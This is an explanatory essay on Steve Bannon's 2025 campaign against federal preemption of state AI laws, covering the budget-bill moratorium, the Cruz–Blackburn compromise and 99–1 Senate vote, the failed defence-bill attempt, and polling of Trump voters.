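# Steve Bannon's 2025 fight against federal preemption of state AI laws

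## What federal preemption is, and why Bannon opposed it

In 2025 the Trump administration and its Republican allies in Congress tried three times to stop states from regulating artificial intelligence (AI). They wrote a ten-year ban into that year's budget bill, they looked for a way to add a similar ban to the yearly defence bill, and in December President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. Democrats and consumer groups opposed these efforts, and so did Steve Bannon, who had been chief strategist in Trump's first White House and was still one of the president's loudest supporters.

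Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It rests on a clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme when the two conflict. Congress can choose how much state law to displace. For example, it lets states set a minimum wage higher than the federal one. When Congress displaces state rules, it usually replaces them with its own, as it did in 1990 with national standards for food labels.

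A moratorium on state AI laws blocks state rules without requiring Congress to write federal ones. For a fixed period, states either cannot enforce their own AI laws or lose federal money if they do. Congress had done something similar for one kind of tax. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access, and Congress put no federal tax in their place. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* therefore slightly overstates the case when it says Congress had "never really done" this before. The AI moratorium was broader, though. The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 200 state laws that it would probably override, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties warned that it would nullify laws on deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams.

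Some supporters of preemption saw the problem early. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a technology conference in February 2025, "We can't preempt something with nothing." A few months later he became one of the moratorium's main advocates in the House. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pair preemption with a national regulatory framework, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026).

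### The case for a pause

Obsolete traces the idea to Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon. Thierer set it out in May 2024 in *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. He counted more than 700 AI proposals before Congress and the state legislatures. Colorado had just passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, and its governor had signed it despite worrying publicly that such laws would "tamper innovation and deter competition."

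Thierer's "learning period" would have restrained the federal government as well as the states. It would have blocked any new general-purpose AI regulator, any new licensing scheme and open-ended liability for algorithms, and it would have preempted state and local rules that interfered with a national market. Existing civil rights, consumer protection and intellectual property laws would have stayed in force, as would some state powers over education, insurance and law enforcement. The pause was meant to let small firms and open-source developers grow, and to let lawmakers find out which harms were real before they wrote rules about them. This argument has some merit. AI covers many loosely related methods with thousands of uses, and the International Center for Law and Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* warns that a law written for all of them will restrict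 harmless uses or miss new ones.

*How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025) presented the proposal to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025. The committee added a moratorium to the budget bill in May.

The simplest argument for preemption is cost. A company that sells an AI service online sells it in every state, so it may have to track 50 sets of definitions, reporting duties and penalties. Google can afford the lawyers, but a company of ten people probably can't, which is why the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called a 50-state patchwork "a startup killer." By 2025 more than 1,000 bills were pending, according to Thierer in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*. Most bills, however, never become law.

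A more fundamental argument for preemption rests on interstate commerce. Nearly all AI products cross state lines, and the American Enterprise Institute argues that the Constitution gives this sort of problem to Congress. Without preemption, the largest states end up governing the rest. Thierer called this the "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital, in testimony to the House. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) discusses Vice President J.D. Vance's more partisan argument that preemption would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future.

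Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, also tied it to competition with China. His committee titled its fact sheet on the provision "Investing In AI and Beating China in the AI Race." Obsolete replies that China regulates AI far more strictly than the United States does. In June 2025, Chinese companies even switched off their chatbots' image recognition during the national college entrance exams, yet Chinese companies had still cut the American lead from years to months. This is a good answer to the claim that regulation itself loses the race, but a weaker one to the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because China's national rules are the same throughout the country.

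### Bannon's objections

Bannon made his case mainly on War Room, his daily podcast, where he urges his audience to contact members of Congress while a vote is still open. Mike Davis, a lawyer close to Trump who runs the Article III Project, a conservative legal advocacy group, worked with Bannon against the moratorium. Joe Allen covers AI for War Room and wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book against transhumanism (the project of remaking human beings through technology), with a foreword by Bannon.

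All three men were arguing with people on their own side. *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* (Woolf) describes a split in Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement. The tech right, which included Andreessen, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel and had Cruz as an ally in Congress, wanted AI built fast and regulated lightly. The MAGA populists, among them Bannon, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, were nationalists who distrusted Silicon Valley and had already fought it over visas for foreign engineers. There may be more than two camps. In January 2026 a reporter for The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, told Bannon that she counted four coalitions competing for Trump's attention on AI, three of them united against the accelerationists (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). Republican voters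 leaned towards the populists. In a Pew survey that Salon cites, 56% of them worried that AI regulation would not go far enough.

In July 2025, after the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the budget bill, Bannon told Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, that he was against "a completely unregulated AI driven by four people," but he did not describe himself as an opponent of the technology. The four were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI. He later added Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

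Not all five men backed the moratorium. Amodei had argued in the New York Times that it was "far too blunt an instrument," and Musk had supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest developers to guard against catastrophic harm. But all five have power over the technology, and Bannon objected to that power however they used it. On War Room in November 2025, he mocked the industry's leaders as "boy geniuses" and said he "wouldn't trust these people to do anything," according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector* (2025). Two weeks later, he complained that AI companies faced less regulation than someone who wanted a licence to do nails on Capitol Hill, according to NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*.

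Davis told Nguyen that the "AI oligarchs" wanted to steal copyrighted work, harm children for profit and silence conservatives, and that a moratorium would give them ten years of "AI amnesty." The phrase was good politics but somewhat unfair, because Thierer's proposal left general laws in force. A company that defrauded its customers with AI would still have committed fraud. The amnesty would have applied to harms that only AI-specific laws cover.

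Bannon also worried about jobs, partly because of Amodei, who warned in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which reported the warning, Bannon predicted that AI would "eviscerate" administrative, managerial and technical jobs for people under 30 and that the losses would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. The state laws that the attorneys general were defending dealt with deepfakes and rents rather than layoffs, so the connection to preemption is not obvious. But Allen said in The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* that states can "throw sand in the gears." On that view, even a state law unrelated to employment is useful because it slows AI development. Thierer would agree that state laws have this effect, which is why he wanted them stopped.

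Other conservatives emphasized states' rights more than Bannon did. Greene accused those who wrote the moratorium of "destroying federalism", and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said that preemption "takes away our sovereignty." The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that states would lose the ability to protect their citizens, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Bannon's more specific complaint to Nguyen was about Cruz's version, which tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. He said this would make Republican states choose between protecting people from AI and getting them rural internet. The numbers partly support him. Obsolete found that Montana and New York were due similar amounts of broadband money under the existing federal programme, but Montana's came to 22 percent of its state budget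 and New York's to 0.3 percent. After a revision in late June 2025, though, a state would risk its whole share of that money only if it accepted some of a new $500 million, which it could decline. Still, the pressure would have fallen most heavily on poor rural states and hardly at all on the rich Democratic states whose laws the moratorium's supporters complained about.

Bannon's largest fear was that AI would bring the "most fundamental radical transformation in all human history," as he put it in a broadcast that Salon reported in June 2025. He called Amodei, Musk and Altman "the four horsemen of the apocalypse" (he named only three), said the men building AI wanted money, power and eternal life, and added, "It must be stopped." Salon connects these remarks to self-improving AI, meaning systems that build better versions of themselves until nobody can control the process. Bannon does not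 describe such systems in the remarks Salon quotes, but in The Harvard Salient's *An Interview with Steve Bannon* he spoke of a "convergence to a singularity", the usual name for the point at which that control is lost. In October 2025 he signed a public statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

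All of these arguments have a religious element. Allen told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind was "among the most blasphemous endeavors" a person could undertake. He told Salon that he did not think Bannon meant the horsemen literally, but that Bannon was probably being literal when he called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit.

### A moratorium or a federal standard

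Supporters of the moratorium often said that state AI laws conflict. Obsolete asked them for an example of two laws that a company could not obey at the same time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that backed the moratorium, answered that state legislation contained 57 different definitions of AI. Differing definitions no doubt add expense, but a company can still comply with all of them. Colorado's AI law tells employers to keep hiring data, while California's privacy law lets people have their data deleted. The two laws don't conflict, because California's makes an exception for data that another law requires a company to keep. Obsolete says that in practice companies follow the strictest rule that applies to them.

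This addresses the claim that state laws conflict, but not the Sacramento Effect. If companies follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, that state effectively sets policy for the other 49. That seems a fair complaint, and a federal standard would address it. A moratorium would address it only if Congress used the time to write that standard.

AEI thinks a moratorium would push Congress to act, because members could no longer avoid hard decisions by pointing to the states' regulations. The history of privacy law suggests otherwise. California passed a data privacy law in 2018, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, pointed out in 2024 that Congress still had not passed a national one. He blamed companies that ask for federal rules and then lobby against them. Nguyen adds that Congress cannot agree on whether a federal privacy law should preempt stricter state ones. Whichever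 explanation is right, a moratorium on state privacy laws in 2018 would have left Americans for years with neither state laws nor a federal one. Amodei predicted the same result for AI: "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop."

AEI's argument also overlooks companies' incentives. Companies ask Congress for a national rule largely because state rules are a nuisance to them. If those rules were suspended for ten years, nearly four times as long as ChatGPT had then been on the market, companies would have much less reason to ask. A patchwork of state laws can justify preemption, but it is a poor reason to suspend those laws before their replacement exists. A narrower measure would be easier to defend. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* favours a much smaller moratorium, and *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary on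 the Senate vote, raises the possibility of preempting one type of AI rule at a time, whenever Congress has a bill ready to replace it.

Bannon's states' rights argument would still count against a strong federal standard, since a strict federal law displaces state law as much as a weak one does. His other reasons mostly favor federal action. Someone who distrusts five powerful men, and fears that they will build a machine nobody can control, should want a regulator with more reach than any one state has.

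In May 2025, Bannon said that AI "may have tremendous upside for man" but "has to be reviewed, thought through", according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025). The quote doesn't specify who should review it. He was more definite a year later, when he and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter that compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation and asked the president to have the most powerful models tested before release. "We must have mandatory testing and government approval," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Even the administration officials who liked testing had backed away from approval. Davis had moved in the same direction as Bannon. On War Room, he described the industry's original aim as "total amnesty", with no federal rules, and treated preemption with enforceable safeguards as a different matter, according to South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*.

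None of this proves that Bannon would trade the state laws away, since a person could consistently want both federal approval of a handful of very powerful models and state laws on deepfakes or rents. But it shows how far he stood from Thierer. Requiring the government to approve a model before release is a licensing scheme, which Thierer's learning period would have barred the federal government from creating.

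## The ten-year moratorium in the budget bill, May to July 2025

The moratorium filled about three pages of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1*, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which was more than 900 pages long. It came just after a $500 million grant to the Commerce Department for modernising federal computer systems with AI. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The last term covered any process derived from statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, a classification or a recommendation and materially influences a human decision, so a credit score would probably qualify.

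States could still enforce provisions that carried a criminal penalty, and laws that met three conditions. A law's main purpose and effect had to be removing obstacles to AI or speeding up procedures such as permitting. It could not put substantive requirements on AI, such as design rules or civil liability, unless federal law imposed them or a general law imposed the same ones on comparable systems without AI. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost. The drafters joined these conditions with "and." Taken literally, this meant that a general consumer law that regulated AI had to promote AI as well as treat everyone alike. The drafters probably didn't intend this, but states would have had to argue the point in court.

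The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting "present." The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025) records that two Republicans voted against it and no Democrats voted for it.

On 3 June Greene said she had not known the moratorium was in the bill when she voted for it. "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there," she wrote on X. She said she would vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium, which she called a "poison pill," according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigned against the moratorium. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who had proposed it in the House, admitted that "we didn't socialize it" well enough among Republicans. The House passed the final bill in July by 218 to 214, so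 Greene and one other Republican could have defeated it by switching their votes.

### Cruz and the broadband money

Republicans were moving the bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, everything in such a bill has to concern the budget. A flat ban on enforcing state laws costs the federal government nothing, and several senators doubted that it would qualify, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal grants.

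The grants came from BEAD (Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment), a $42.45 billion programme that pays states to extend internet access. Cruz's first version would have let the Commerce Department take this money back from states that regulated AI, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) explained. By 25 June Cruz was presenting a milder revision, which he said applied only to states that took some of the new $500 million. On 27 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, affirmed that the provision satisfied the Byrd rule.

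Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said the new text still held all $42 billion "hostage." *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), found that she was at least partly right. One subsection applied the moratorium only to states that accepted new money, but another let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds" from a state that broke the moratorium, without distinguishing new grants from old ones. A state that already had $500 million for broadband and accepted another $5 million could therefore lose the whole $505 million if it later enforced an AI law, even by mistake. A state that declined the $5 million would be safe unless the department took back its old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, and then offered the money again with the new conditions.

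Cruz's office conceded part of this. On 30 June it said that states could lose existing broadband money, but only if they took the extra money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Cantwell answered that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, could force states to take it by rejecting any broadband plan that left it out. That would have been an aggressive use of his power, but Lutnick had already described the bill in terms that were odd for a voluntary grant. He had said publicly that it created "a single national standard for AI," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025).

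### The deal with Blackburn

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opposed the moratorium from early on. On 24 June he went on War Room and vowed to remove it from the bill, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. If all 47 Democrats voted to remove it, opponents needed four of the Senate's 53 Republicans. Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had also objected.

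Cruz tried to win Blackburn back. She had earlier suggested a two-year pause with exemptions for civil lawsuits and children's online safety, according to Axios (2025). On Sunday 29 June the two senators agreed on a five-year pause that would let states keep enforcing laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of people's names, images, voices and likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, citing Politico, reports that Blackburn hoped the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act get through Cruz's committee.

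The compromise exempted such laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden." In a second commentary titled *The AI Moratorium*, published at 9:55 that evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that this clause would probably undo what Blackburn had negotiated.

Their main example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects musicians. LawAI explains in another commentary that the act forbids anyone to reproduce an artist's voice without permission, by any technological means. If Tennessee tried to enforce it against a company selling an app that imitates country singers, the state would point out that the compromise exempted voice and likeness laws. The company would reply that the exemption covers only laws that don't burden AI disproportionately, and that this one falls almost entirely on AI companies, because few other people can copy a voice convincingly.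 Tennessee might answer that the condition applies only to the last item on the list of exemptions, common law. Arnold and Bullock thought this argument unlikely to succeed, because a comma separates the condition from the list, which suggests that it governs every item. They also thought that the company could sue without waiting for the Commerce Department to act.

Supporters of the deal read it differently. Chilson thought the longer list of exemptions made Blackburn's laws more likely to survive, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* predicted that states would abuse the exemption to pass AI laws under other names. A judge might well hesitate to read a condition so strictly that it cancels the examples that precede it. Still, Blackburn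 wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians, and the deal gave them at most a good chance of winning a lawsuit.

### From Monday morning to Tuesday's vote

Nguyen reconstructed the events of Monday 30 June from interviews with Bannon and Davis and from messages that lobbyists sent at the time. Davis called Bannon at 8 a.m. and asked for the first hour of War Room. Bannon hesitated because he had other parts of the bill to push and assumed that Blackburn's deal had settled the matter. "Is it at that stage?" he asked. Davis told him that the compromise was worse than the original. That was an exaggeration, since the deal halved the moratorium's length, but it had some basis. The earlier Senate text had exempted general laws whether or not they burdened AI disproportionately.

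Davis went on air and urged viewers to call their senators. He later told Nguyen that, by his own count, "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts" with their home-state senators over the day and night. Spread evenly over the Senate, that is about 90 contacts per office, which staff would notice but could handle.

As soon as Davis was off air, Bannon spoke by phone with Blackburn. By his account, he told her that War Room's audience loved her and would back her with as many calls and texts as she needed, and that she didn't have to compromise. At about 2 p.m. a lobbyist texted Nguyen that Blackburn seemed to be preparing an amendment to strip the moratorium out. At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on War Room that she had abandoned the deal, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters that she supported it. Bannon said he had just been on the phone with her and "she told me she was a no."

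Blackburn confirmed it at 8 p.m., and an hour later she filed her amendment with Cantwell as cosponsor. According to Nguyen, the unofficial count was then 50 to 50, with Blackburn, Hawley and Paul joining the Democrats. Then Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, signed on. Cruz was still hopeful at 10 p.m., when he told a reporter, "The night is young."

Trump had reportedly approved the five-year deal over the weekend, and the moratorium's supporters expected him to endorse it publicly and bring Republicans back into line. Davis said he texted Trump directly and advised him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State AI Laws* (2025). A rumour spread that Trump would issue a statement at 1 a.m., but he issued none that night.

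Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to strike the moratorium. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced his retirement, voted against it. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, senators had by then taken at least 45 votes in a single session, a record, and Blackburn's amendment was the only one that had passed. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on 4 July.

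### What 99 to 1 meant

Nguyen calls the 52 Republican votes to strike the moratorium "a blatant demonstration of MAGA political capital." Chilson, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, instead said that Republican leaders arranged the vote after Blackburn's reversal had thrown their side into chaos. He said they wanted a 100–0 vote to reunite the party before the vote on the whole bill and to signal that the tally didn't reflect senators' real positions, but Tillis, who had hardly been involved, prevented a unanimous result. Chilson called the outcome "a really close win for opponents of the moratorium."

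Chilson's explanation is probably right, although he had backed the moratorium and so had a motive to make its defeat look narrow. It explains why Cruz voted to delete his own provision, which a sudden change of heart does not. Republican leaders also had good reason to want unity, because the whole bill passed the Senate only 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie (Inside Privacy, *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*). Mowshowitz, who was delighted to see the moratorium fail, saw no reason to doubt Chilson.

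If Chilson is right, we can't infer from the tally how many senators opposed the moratorium, let alone how many changed their minds because of War Room. Monday night's informal count is better evidence, and it showed the opponents ahead by a vote or two. Davis said at the time that more Republicans were about to defect. That may have been true, but the leaders gave up before it was tested.

### How much was Bannon's doing

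Bannon called the vote "our Lexington and Concord against AI," after the battles that began the American Revolution. Nguyen reported that Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists, who had been tracking the shifting votes, credited the outcome entirely to Bannon and Davis. This is fairly good evidence, since the lobbyists had little reason to flatter the men who had beaten them. Jason Van Beek, the chief government affairs officer of the Future of Life Institute, said things "basically went down the way Mike Davis and Steve Bannon describe." His statement is slightly weaker evidence, because his organisation had also opposed the moratorium and he was endorsing their account rather than giving his own.

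Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had talked her out of the deal, though her staff would probably have denied it either way. Bannon announced her decision two hours before she did, which suggests that he was in close touch with her but doesn't show that he persuaded her.

The timing of LawAI's analysis is a bigger problem for Bannon's claim. Arnold and Bullock published it on Sunday night, ten hours before Davis's phone call. Transformer reports that advocacy groups passed it to Senate leaders on Monday, while Bannon and Davis were lobbying Blackburn. It doubts that she would have changed her position without LawAI and two campaign groups, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Blackburn's explanation is consistent with both accounts. She said the deal was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators,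 and conservatives," as MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reports. Her exemptions were supposed to cover children and creators, and LawAI had just explained why they might not. But the exemptions had nothing to do with conservatives, which was Davis's complaint.

People with no connection to War Room had also opposed the moratorium for a month. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, led a letter from 17 Republican governors. The 40 state attorneys general had also written. Americans for Responsible Innovation helped organise more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators and gather over 25,000 petitions from voters, nearly three times Davis's count of contacts (though signing a petition takes less effort than calling a senator). By the time Bannon took up the cause in earnest, Hawley and Paul already opposed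 the moratorium, and the outcome depended on one or two senators. On Monday morning, he had thought the fight was over.

Bannon could, however, assure Blackburn that Trump's voters would forgive her for leaving her deal, and by his account he more or less did. LawAI could show her that the deal might fail Tennessee's singers, but neither it nor the other advocacy groups could give her that assurance. Trump had just pushed Tillis into retirement for criticising the bill, and Thierer told Nguyen that many Republicans "live in fear" of a primary challenge if they oppose Trump's priorities. Bannon probably mattered because he made it safe for one senator to do what many others had already given her reasons to do. Davis may have mattered as much by keeping Trump quiet, though the only evidence for that is Davis's word, and Trump may simply have wanted his bill passed without another fight.

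### What the opponents were worried about

Bannon's largest fears about AI had little to do with the result. According to Mowshowitz, who worries about catastrophic risk himself, hardly anyone in the fight mentioned it publicly except the podcaster Joe Rogan. The Republicans who decided the matter talked about privacy, children, copyright, bias against conservatives and, above all, large technology companies. Thierer, on the losing side, told the Associated Press that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" had made the difference. Mowshowitz presumes that larger fears influenced some people in the background. This is plausible, since the Future of Life Institute exists mainly because of those fears.

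Transformer calls the vote a victory for "anti-tech groups" rather than for AI safety. Blackburn's behaviour supports this. She accepted a five-year moratorium when she believed it spared laws on children and performers, even though it would still have blocked state laws against catastrophic harm, and she withdrew when she learned that it might not spare them. Transformer bets that a moratorium aimed only at laws like California's SB 1047 would have passed. That seems likely, and the obvious next step for the moratorium's supporters was to write exemptions for children and musicians that worked. That same week, Guthrie said he would look for another route to preemption.

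## The defence bill of late 2025 and Bannon's allies in Congress

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025 through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defence policy and spending. On 17 November, House majority leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders were considering adding a provision to override state AI laws. Scalise and Sacks led the effort and wanted to prevent regulation in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). In September, California had enacted SB 53, which sets transparency and safety requirements for the largest AI developers. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, but the governor had not yet signed it.

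Congress is under strong pressure to pass a defence bill, so members often attach unrelated measures that would struggle on their own. The timing also suited Scalise. Mitchell (2025) reported in *Moratorium on state AI regulation reemerges* that the House and Senate were already in final negotiations over the bill. Such negotiations produce a single text, which members accept or reject as a whole. In July Blackburn had removed the moratorium with an amendment, but if Scalise had got his provision into the negotiated text, its opponents would probably have had to vote against the entire defence bill to stop it.

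Supporters of preemption needed Democratic votes to pass it in the defence bill. Republicans had passed the budget bill without Democrats through reconciliation, but the defence bill was ordinary legislation, so the 53 Republican senators needed at least seven more votes to end debate. Nguyen explained in *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* that Democrats and Republicans on the Armed Services Committees would first have had to agree on the language. The advantage of the defence bill was that the Byrd rule applies only to reconciliation, so supporters could write a plain ban without attaching it to broadband money.

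In June, opponents of preemption had needed the votes of a few Republican senators, who have reason to care what War Room's audience thinks of them. By November, it was the supporters who needed votes, and they needed them from Democrats, over whom Bannon has no influence.

### From Trump's post to the final text

Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wrote on Monday night that the preemption measure was "a poison pill and we will block it." Trump endorsed it on Truth Social on Tuesday 18 November. He wrote that state overregulation threatened the investment driving the economy, and that Congress should "put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill."

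DeSantis objected within hours. "Sneaking it into the defense bill is an insult to voters," he wrote, and that Friday he compared the plan to mask mandates during the pandemic, according to the Daily Herald's *The surprising issue driving a wedge between Trump and his MAGA base*. *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (Nusca, 2025) reported that Sanders, who had organised the Republican governors' letter in June, told Washington to "drop the preemption plan now." Governor Spencer Cox of Utah wrote that the country had already let social media companies harm its children and shouldn't repeat the mistake.

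Democrats organised by letter. On 20 November Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked his Democratic colleagues to "stand united and commit to opposing the NDAA," in a letter that the Office of Sen. Markey (2025) published. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose any preemption language in the bill. On 26 November 81 House Democrats wrote to the leaders of both chambers, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025). They pointed out that Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 and that OpenAI and Meta had spoken well of it, which made it hard to present the law as ruinous. (OpenAI and Meta paid their compliments when the governor signed the law, so these cost them little.)

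The language of Scalise's proposal was still unknown on 2 December, Adams (2025) wrote in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*. Supporters were assuring sceptics that it would do more than ban state rules, according to The Dynamist's *Trump Calls for Federal AI Standard w/Dean Ball* (2025). Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* later described the proposal as overriding most state AI laws without putting a federal framework in their place. If Axios is right, Scalise was asking Democrats for roughly what they had voted against in July and offering them nothing in return.

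On 2 December he told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision and that he was looking at other places, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported. Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had heard that the provision had "lost its momentum" and "doesn't have enough support," according to The Daily Signal. Congressional leaders released the bill's final text without the provision on 7 December.

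### What Bannon did

Bannon attacked the plan on War Room on 19 November, the day after Trump's post. "They're trying to slip this into another 9,000 page, must-pass NDAA," he said, "in the dark of night," NBC News reported. His complaint about secrecy was half right. Trump had demanded the measure publicly, but its text was secret, and Greene had already voted for one moratorium without noticing it. Saying "they" also conveniently let Bannon condemn the plan without mentioning Trump's endorsement.

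In the same broadcast, Bannon complained that AI companies faced less regulation than manicurists. He repeated the comparison in an interview for NBC News' *AI becomes a political wedge issue, creating odd bedfellows across parties*, with a nail salon in place of the manicurist. Like the phrase "AI amnesty," the comparison leaves out general laws such as those on fraud and copyright, but it is true that no one needed a licence to build a powerful model. It also supports local regulation, perhaps more than Bannon noticed, because the District of Columbia, not Congress, licenses manicurists on Capitol Hill.

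Bannon told NBC that the companies were "totally out of control" and that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing we're dealing with right now." By 25 November he, Carlson and the activist Laura Loomer were warning that Trump's support for AI would cost Republicans the 2026 election, according to ABC News' *Inside MAGA's growing fight to stop Trump's AI revolution* (2025).

The record shows that Bannon was active, but not that he affected the outcome. In June, Blackburn had changed her position a few hours after a phone call, and lobbyists on the losing side credited Bannon. No similar evidence has emerged for the defence bill. Scalise and Rogers didn't mention him when they explained why the provision was failing, and neither did John Thune, the Senate majority leader, who told Fox News only that it was "controversial, as you know."

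Democratic opposition was probably enough to defeat the provision. A draft executive order against state AI laws also hurt the White House's cause when it leaked during the negotiations, because by Nguyen's account it looked like an attempt to concentrate power in Sacks's hands. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, the group's president, Brad Carson, credited the defeat to parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders and workers. More than 290 state legislators had written to Congress. Carson was praising his own side, but he had no obvious reason to omit Bannon if he thought Bannon's part had been decisive.

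A weaker case for Bannon's influence is that he helped keep the Republican Party divided, when a united party might have won Democratic votes with concessions elsewhere in the bill. But DeSantis and Sanders also helped divide the party, and they had state laws of their own to defend.

### What Trump's voters thought

Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative strategist who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said of Trump that "MAGA is his base, and MAGA is not for this." Two polls from that month, both commissioned by opponents of preemption, are relevant to his claim.

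The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, worked with the polling company YouGov to ask voters about Congress "adding a provision to a military spending bill" to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence." According to the institute's *Poll*, 57 percent were opposed, 19 percent were in favour and 24 percent were unsure. Among Trump voters, opposition fell short of a majority at 43 percent, with 25 percent in favour and 32 percent unsure, though the institute advertised "majorities across parties." Its press release, which appears in the National Law Review's *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025), gives no sample size and offers the methodology on request.

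The other poll is more informative because its questions framed the issue in several ways. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, surveyed 2,257 likely voters online on 24 and 25 November, though fewer answered the later questions. The table shows the main results from the group's *National AI Toplines* (2025), with the percentage against preemption followed by the percentage for it.

| Question | All voters | Republicans |
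|---|---|---|
| Should states be allowed to make their own AI laws? | 52–35 | 47–41 |
| Does the provision belong in the defence bill? (asked with each party's argument) | 48–30 | 32–44 |
| Should states be able to add to a federal minimum, or should there be a single national standard? | 53–34 | 38–46 |
| If Congress passed a minimum standard, should states still be able to add rules? | 56–31 | 44–40 |

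Republicans changed sides twice. They learned from the second question that their party wanted the provision and that Democrats opposed it, which probably explains most of the first change. The last two questions are nearly the same, yet Republicans favoured preemption when it meant "a single national standard" and leaned against it when it meant preventing states from acting. Many evidently had no settled view. YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025), which put a plain question to 14,928 adults on 26 November, also suggests this, since no answer drew more than 30 percent.

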